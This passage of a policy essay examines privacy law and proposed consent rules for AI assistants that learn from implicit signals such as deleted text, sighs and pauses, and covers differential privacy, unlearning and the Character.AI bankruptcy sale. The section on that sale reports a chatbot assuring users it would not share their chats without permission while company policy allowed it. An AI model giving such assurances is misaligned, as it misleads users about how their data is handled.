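| In force since | August 2024 | January 2025 |
| Main protection | A company needs opt-in consent | A person can tell a business to limit its use |
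| Main limit | Covers only data used, or meant for use, to identify someone | Excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information" |

California's exclusion applies to most signals in the cases so far. If software uses a headset's measurements of a user's brain activity to infer that she is annoyed, those measurements are neural data. Her typing and gaze are not, even if software draws the same inference from them. An "annoyed" label based on typing or gaze may still be personal information that she can ask to see, but it gets no extra protection as neural data.

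Legislators had a reason to limit the definition of neural data. Every keystroke begins with activity in the nervous system, so a definition that included the effects of that activity might cover almost everything people do. Montana's 2025 law explicitly excludes such effects and gives pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate as examples, which seems to exclude sighs too. The strongest protection therefore goes to signals that few companies can yet collect, rather than to those from the mice and microphones already on most desks.

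The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, adopted in November 2025 by the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, takes a broader approach. It also addresses non-neural data that can reveal mental states, such as eye tracking. This scope fits people's interests better, because a correct guess about someone's mood exposes them equally whichever sensor it came from. But like a wider version of the EU's ban on emotion recognition, it could also reach a chatbot that merely responds to a complaint. The recommendation is not binding, and the United States announced in 2025 that it was leaving UNESCO.

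### A deleted sentence, a sigh and a pause

Suppose a customer speaks and types to an assistant on an airline's website. Another company supplies the assistant and can train on what it collects. She types a sentence and deletes it, sighs into the microphone, and waits ten seconds before accepting a new flight. The table applies the laws of more than one state to her, although she can live in only one.

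| Signal | Wiretapping law | California's right to know | Biometric and neural laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted sentence | Arguable, if a script sent it to the supplier | Yes, if a business stored it under her name | No |
| Recorded sigh | Arguable for her words, weak for the sigh | Yes, for the clip and for a mood label in her profile | Only if software made a voiceprint |
| Ten-second pause | Probably not | Yes, if a business stored it under her name | No |

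The deleted sentence has contents in the ordinary sense, but the supplier could reply that it was never a message, because she decided not to send it. It would be odd if the law protected what people say to an airline better than what they decide not to say. Her lawyers could also use the reasoning in *Rogers* against the airline. A party to a call may record it because the other person knows that he is listening, but someone who has not yet pressed "Send" does not know that anyone is reading. *Rogers* and *Ribas* both involved words spoken to someone, so neither settles how the law treats unsent text.

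Another part of the California Act may help with the recorded sigh. Section 632 forbids anyone, including the parties, from recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. The customer might reasonably expect an airline to record her, so the rule would probably better protect someone in the room who was on a private call of her own. The sigh adds little to either person's claim, although it may be what the supplier most wants for training.

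The customer has little more than a right to see a number for the pause. If the supplier keeps that number without her name, she loses even that right, and the model can still learn from it. If the airline had built the assistant itself, it would also have a good defence to most claims under section 631, even though the model could have learned the same things from the same three signals.

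## Rules proposed for deployed assistants, tested on the cases

A developer could give people more control over how it uses their sighs and pauses than American law requires. Google and Apple have published advice on handling implicit feedback, but mostly for simpler products, such as apps that recommend songs or running routes.

*Feedback + Control*, a chapter of a guidebook by Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team, advises designers who log implicit feedback to tell users and "get their permission up front". It also says users should be able to see the data, ideally edit it, and opt out of having some of their behaviour logged. Apple's *Implicit feedback* is less demanding. It tells app developers to keep the data secure, explain how they get and share it, and let people restrict where it goes, but does not mention asking permission first. It also warns that behaviour is poor evidence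 of intent, since someone may view a photo, send it to a friend and add it to a shared album without liking it.

Neither guide covers deleted sentences, involuntary reactions or reward signals. The table lists six rules that would cover them. The rules marked "new" are based on the arguments about the earlier cases, and nobody seems to have proposed them in this form.

| Rule | Origin |
|---|---|
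| Allow in-session adaptation more freely than training | New |
| Treat withdrawn text as never sent | New |
| Require opt-in for involuntary reactions | Narrower than a recommendation by Stanford researchers |
| Tell users which signals feed which rewards | More detailed than Google's advice |
| Infer satisfaction with the output, but not emotions or traits | Partly new, and close to an American model bill |
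| Renew permission when the purpose or recipient changes | Wider than a proposal about selling companies |

### Adapting to a user without training on her

If an assistant gives a shorter answer after a sigh and then forgets the sigh, the person who sighed gets the whole benefit. Most of the benefit goes to the company and its other customers if the developer trains on the sigh, and the change is hard to undo. Forgetting is also the technical default. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that a language model retains nothing from a conversation once it has produced its output, and that any memory comes from the app developers build around it.

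Christakis makes the closest published proposal in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*. After comparing the policies of five large chatbots, he recommends letting users keep their chat history without allowing training. Google's Gemini did not offer this choice when he wrote, because turning off the setting that permitted wider use of chats generally also stopped Gemini from saving them.

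The best objection is that training is no longer the main danger. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* argues that it now matters more whether a user's prompts shape the system's understanding of her, and what the company can do with that understanding. An assistant that remembered every sigh could build a detailed profile of a user without changing its weights, and could use her mood against her within one conversation.

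The rule therefore needs two limits. The adaptation has to serve the person it responds to, and it has to end with the session unless that person agrees to have it remembered for longer. The man asking about roast chicken could still get his shorter answer, but OpenAI would need a separate reason to keep the audio for 30 days. A company using Google's Affective Dialog could detect a caller's anger but could not use it to talk her out of a valid complaint. Outsiders would find the second limit hard to check.

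### Treating withdrawn text as never sent

Under this rule, software could use unfinished text where needed to save a draft or suggest the next word, but the developer could not analyse the text, train on it or count how often people deleted something. The main argument for the rule is that someone who deletes a sentence has usually decided not to communicate it. People could also understand the rule without reading a policy, because it matches what they expect a "Send" button to do.

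The hardest case for the rule is a person who types that she wants to die, deletes it, and asks about the weather instead. A developer that read the deleted sentence might save her life. The rule allows a program on her own device to recognise the sentence and show her a crisis line number without telling anyone, but it does not allow the developer to alert a relative or the police. Some people will think this leaves her at too much risk, though if users knew that deleted words could bring the police, many would presumably stop typing them.

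The rule would have barred Facebook from counting withheld posts across five million accounts without asking the users. Das and Kramer could have recruited volunteers instead, but volunteers who knew about the counting might have withheld more or fewer posts than usual, so the rule would have made the results somewhat less accurate.

At Meta, the recorder would have had to keep only the final version of each message. Models could not then have learned from how employees corrected their sentences, but they could still have learned from mistakes employees made when navigating menus.

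### Asking before learning from involuntary reactions

Stanford researchers recommended that developers train on chats only if users opt in. The case for opt-in is stronger for sighs, frowns and shifts of gaze, because a person who cannot hold back a reaction can only control whether software learns from it, and her silence is too weak a sign that she agrees to that.

OpenAI's policy on voice recordings already meets this standard, because it trains on the audio only if the user chooses to share it. Mistral would have to start asking users for permission. The EMPATHIC researchers could still have concealed which reactions mattered, but they would have had to tell participants that software might learn from the recordings. The standard does little for the sister at the kitchen table, because her brother cannot opt in for her.

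A refusal should also not count against anyone. *I Prefer not to Say* (2022) tested models that use optional personal information, on eight real datasets and one artificial one. Models that used all the available information were less likely to give a favourable result to people who had declined to share theirs. A different training method could prevent this, but it moderately reduced performance. An assistant could make a similar mistake if it treated a user's refusal to allow camera access as evidence about them.

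### Whether opt-in makes the model worse for everyone else

The main objection to opt-in is that people who agree may differ from people who don't. *Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social media data* (2019) states that researchers who ask for volunteers end up with models of the sort of people who volunteer. Little direct evidence exists for AI assistants, but medical researchers have studied the problem for decades.

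de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, reviewed 15 studies of consent to the reuse of health records. One Australian study randomly assigned about 1,100 mothers to an opt-in or an opt-out procedure for linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. Under opt-in 21 per cent agreed, and they tended to be older, richer and better educated than those who did not. Under opt-out almost 96 per cent counted as agreeing, with no such differences. In a breast cancer study from New Zealand that used opt-in, the cancer had spread in 13 per cent of the patients who did not consent, but in only 3 per cent of those who did. A researcher who relied on the volunteers would have badly underestimated how ill the patients were.

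The objection is sound, but how serious it is depends on how people are asked. Across the opt-in studies, about 90 per cent agreed when the question was part of registration or intake, compared with 57 per cent when it came by post. These were different studies of different people, and people may trust a hospital more than a software company. Still, an assistant that required every new user to answer yes or no would probably get a much broader sample than one that hid an opt-in switch in its settings.

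Developers can partly correct for people who don't opt in. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 users, 2,000 of them over 65. If 10 per cent of the older users and 40 per cent of the others opt in, the developer gets data from 200 older people and 3,200 younger ones, so older people make up 6 per cent of the sample instead of 20. Counting each older person's reactions four times restores their share to 20 per cent (800 of 4,000).

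This reweighting works only if the 200 people who opted in resemble the 1,800 who did not, and the developer has to learn people's ages to do it. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023) describes this kind of reweighting as an open problem.

Opt-out does not produce a representative sample either, since GitHub leaves out its business customers and Cursor leaves out everyone in Privacy Mode.

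A developer could also pay a panel of people to be recorded, recruiting enough older users, screen-reader users and slow readers from the start and explaining everything to them. Google PAIR warns that payment is expensive over time, attracts some people more than others and may lower the quality of feedback. But a panel can be small, because at the accuracy Chang and colleagues achieved with mouse and gaze data, a developer would learn as much about average preferences from 10,000 careful comparisons as from roughly 120,000 covert observations.

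Panels can stand in well for users when a developer wants to learn what most people like, but they are poor at revealing rare problems. Some of Cursor's users, for example, presumably write in programming languages that no panel member would know. Panel members also tend to do assigned tasks. A developer could reduce that problem by paying them to use the assistant for their own work for a month.

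### Telling users what each signal does

Google PAIR gives examples of how an app can acknowledge feedback, from "Thanks for your feedback" to "Your next run recommendation won't include hills". With the second, the user knows what will change and when. A coding assistant could give similar notice when it learns from users' behaviour: "When you delete code we suggested, we make similar suggestions less likely for everyone." Users who read that could decide whether to take part, and could point out that they often delete good code.

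Even people who rate answers on purpose may not know what their rating permits. Christakis found that at least two of the five providers let a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down override a user's training opt-out for the entire conversation, not just the rated answer, without warning the user. He recommends that a click never override an opt-out, and that providers offer separate controls for training, product analytics and safety.

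Some developers would object that people could game a reward they understood, or that disclosure would spoil users' natural reactions. A more practical difficulty is that real reward signals combine dozens of measurements, so a complete list would inform almost nobody. Where a reward model works directly from raw data, even its developer may not know how much a pause counts, though it knows that it supplied the pauses. A short list of the signals the developer uses and the purpose of each would be enough, with details available to anyone who wants them.

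Cursor comes fairly close to meeting the rule, since its engineers explained Tab's reward with a worked example in a blog post, although programmers would have to find the post. Anthropic would have had to replace "usage patterns" with a sentence about counting swear words. For Copilot, GitHub would have had to say whether rejecting a suggestion trains the model and whether hesitating before accepting one does.

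### Judging the answer and leaving the person alone

To improve an assistant, a developer needs to know whether its answers were good, but seldom whether the reader is anxious, impatient or dyslexic. The People-First Chatbot Bill, model legislation published by the Consumer Federation of America, addresses classifying users' personality or behaviour when they have not asked for it, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The rule proposed here adds emotions, and explicitly allows developers to make one kind of inference, which is whether the user was satisfied with the output.

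One objection to this rule is that dissatisfaction is itself an emotion, and the EU's AI Act treats satisfaction as one. A workable version would let the developer store conclusions about answers but not about users. The developer could record that an answer disappointed people, without anyone's name, but not that a particular user is easily disappointed. Anthropic could count swear words to chart how each release was doing, but not to keep a tally for each programmer. Chang and colleagues could use reading times to predict which answer a worker preferred, but not to label her dyslexic.

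A chatbot that ignored signs of despair would be dangerous, so the rule also has to let assistants respond to distress during the conversation. Developers may want to keep a record for safety reasons too. Christakis describes one provider that may keep flagged conversations for up to two years but the safety scores it derived from them for seven, and a score is very hard to dispute once the conversation behind it has been deleted.

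### Learning without collecting the recordings

Two techniques let developers learn from people while seeing less of their data. In federated learning, the server sends the current model to each user's device. The device adjusts its copy using the data stored there, and returns only the adjusted weights. The server then averages them:

$$w \leftarrow \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Here $w_k$ are the weights from device $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples on that device, and $n$ is the total number of examples. A laptop could learn from its owner's sighs this way without sending a recording to anyone. The adjusted weights can still reveal something about the data, so developers often combine them under encryption before anyone can inspect a single device's contribution. A laptop could train a small reward model, but the largest language models are far too big for it to train.

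Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a result. The developer adds random noise in a controlled amount. A procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

Changing her data can therefore make any result at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection and more noise.

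Suppose a developer wants to know how many of its 10,000 users sighed at an answer. Each laptop reports the truth with a probability of 75 per cent and the opposite otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone who sighed as from someone who did not, so $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 3 and $\varepsilon$ is about 1.1. If 2,000 people sighed, the developer should receive about 1,500 true reports of a sigh and 2,000 false ones. Someone who sees one user's "yes" can infer only a 43 per cent chance that she sighed. But the developer knows how often reports are false, so it can work backwards from the 3,500 reports to the true figure of 20 per cent, usually to within about one percentage point.

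The protection weakens as the same person sends more such reports. After ten, the factor of 3 can grow to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which guarantees almost nothing. To train a whole model, developers instead limit how much one person's data can change the weights and add noise to every update, and they usually accept a slightly weaker guarantee. The noise tends to obscure patterns in small groups' data first, so a developer that uses differential privacy to protect people may again end up with a model that serves unusual users worse.

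### Why a small effect is not permission

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, argue that neither anonymity nor consent can provide all the protection that privacy policies rely on it for. A company that does not know someone's name may still be able to reach her, draw conclusions about her and treat her accordingly. Consent is also limited, because a company can use what a few people reveal about themselves to infer the same things about everyone who resembles them.

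Differential privacy hides whether any one person contributed data, but its inventors did not design it to hide what is true of people in general. A developer could learn from willing volunteers, with an excellent privacy guarantee for each of them, that slow and irregular reading often indicates dyslexia, and then apply that finding to users who had refused to share anything. A political campaign could use the same methods to learn which messages work best on frightened people.

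A person can still have a claim over how her data is used when it makes almost no difference to the result. Officials may not cast her vote for her, for example, even though a single vote hardly ever changes an election. The comparison has limits, since nobody has a right to help train an assistant. Strong technical protection therefore lowers the standard of permission a developer has to meet, but doesn't remove it. An opt-out that people notice might be enough if the developer collects only a noisy count of sighs, but not if it keeps the recordings.

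A bankruptcy in 2026 shows that protecting people's privacy is a separate question from giving them a say in how their data is used. In November a judge allowed Google to buy data about the former employees of Spirit Airlines for $10 million to train AI. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the data includes an estimated 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams messages. Google agreed to remove identifying details and not to try to restore them. The flight attendants' union dropped its objection only after Google also agreed to leave out medical and disciplinary records and to let an independent assessor, chosen with the union, check the result. Removing names reduced the employees' exposure, while the negotiation gave at least some of them a collective say in what Google could use.

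### Taking data back after training

A user who withdraws before the next training run can withdraw completely, because the developer only has to delete her data. A 30-day waiting period before training would give her time to think, but it would conflict with Cursor's five-hour training cycle, which depends on recent reactions. Cursor would have to either learn more slowly or tell users plainly that they cannot take back their reactions after a few hours.

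After training, the only certain remedy is to retrain the model without her data. This is expensive but straightforward for a model trained once on a fixed dataset. For Composer it may be impossible even in principle, because thirty days of five-hour cycles produce up to 144 versions, each built on the last. If her reactions influenced an early version, other programmers reacted to code that her reactions had helped to shape. Cursor could delete her data and start again from an older version, but the later reactions would still be influenced by hers.

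Machine unlearning is meant to remove a person's data from a trained system with less computation than retraining the whole system. In 2021 Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. With 20 parts, removing one person's data means retraining only about a twentieth of the system. But developers have to build the system this way from the beginning, and splitting the data can make it less accurate.

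Other methods adjust a finished model until it no longer seems to contain particular information. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that a standard form of compression, which stores each weight less precisely, can restore much of that information. On average, language models that had undergone one class of these methods retained 21 per cent of the targeted information before compression and 83 per cent after it.

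It is harder to verify that a model has unlearned a sigh than a fact. Testers can check whether a chatbot still recites a phone number, but they have no comparable question to ask about a sigh, so a user would have to trust the company's word that its effect was gone. Differential privacy helps because a model trained with a strong guarantee is already almost the same as one that never saw the user's data. The guarantee weakens as more people withdraw, since it covers the effect of only one person's data.

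Personal memories are easier to remove than changes to the weights, though Zweifel-Keegan notes that apps often store them as numerical summaries that are hard to delete. An honest assistant would therefore tell people before they opt in: "You can withdraw your recordings until our next training run. After that we will stop using them, but we cannot remove what the model has learned."

### Character.AI and the new owner of old conversations

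People agree to share data with a particular company for a particular purpose, and either the company or the purpose can change. The company changed for programmers who shared their code with Cursor before SpaceX bought it. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, is a more troubling example. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, including its models and its users' chats.

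*DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a Justice Department filing quoted a Character.AI chatbot's answer to users who asked whether it would share their conversations: "Not without your explicit permission". But the company's privacy policy, which it had updated in July while already looking for a buyer, allowed it to transfer personal information if the company was sold. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy & Technology proposed that users should at least have to opt in before their data went to a new owner. The rule tested here extends her proposal to any new recipient or purpose, with or without a sale.

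However, the first signed contract required a court order transferring the chats without anyone's further consent, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for three days. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, describes the attempt to hide that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind it. Character.AI revealed the firm's role only after the judge insisted. Until then, users could not have given meaningful permission even if asked, because they could not have known who would receive their data.

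Forty-two attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. In Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL CHALLENGES PLAN TO AUCTION OFF CHARACTER.AI USERS' PRIVATE CHATS* (2026), they say the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, and that the buyer would not have to honour requests to opt out or delete data. The data also included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it had flagged, so the company could sell these inferences whatever its reason for making them.

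On 2 December Character.AI announced that the same buyer had won the auction with a bid of over 32 million dollars. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that under-18s' accounts and data will not be transferred. The company denies that it is selling to a data buyer and says the chats are moving so that people can keep using their accounts. According to Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*, the court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, advised by an independent privacy ombudsman whose appointment it had ordered.

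The company's explanation is the best objection to renewed permission. Many users would be upset to lose years of conversations because they missed an email, and a bankrupt company has little time to ask them because its platform loses value while it waits. But the new owner could ask each person at her next login whether to keep her account and, separately, whether to allow training on her chats. Her data would stay locked until she answered, and the owner would delete it if she hadn't answered within a year. Character.AI left out minors' accounts, so it could presumably separate other accounts too. Creditors would probably lose little, because accounts that nobody opens again are worth least to a company that actually wants to run the service.

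The rule does much less about the models, which are also being sold. If they were trained on minors' chats, excluding those accounts from the sale will not remove what the models learned. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, argues that the company may have had no legal right to some of the data behind its models, and that the court should pause the sale until it knows how they were built. A new owner can ask users for permission to use the chats it receives, but it is too late to ask permission for the training Character.AI has already done.
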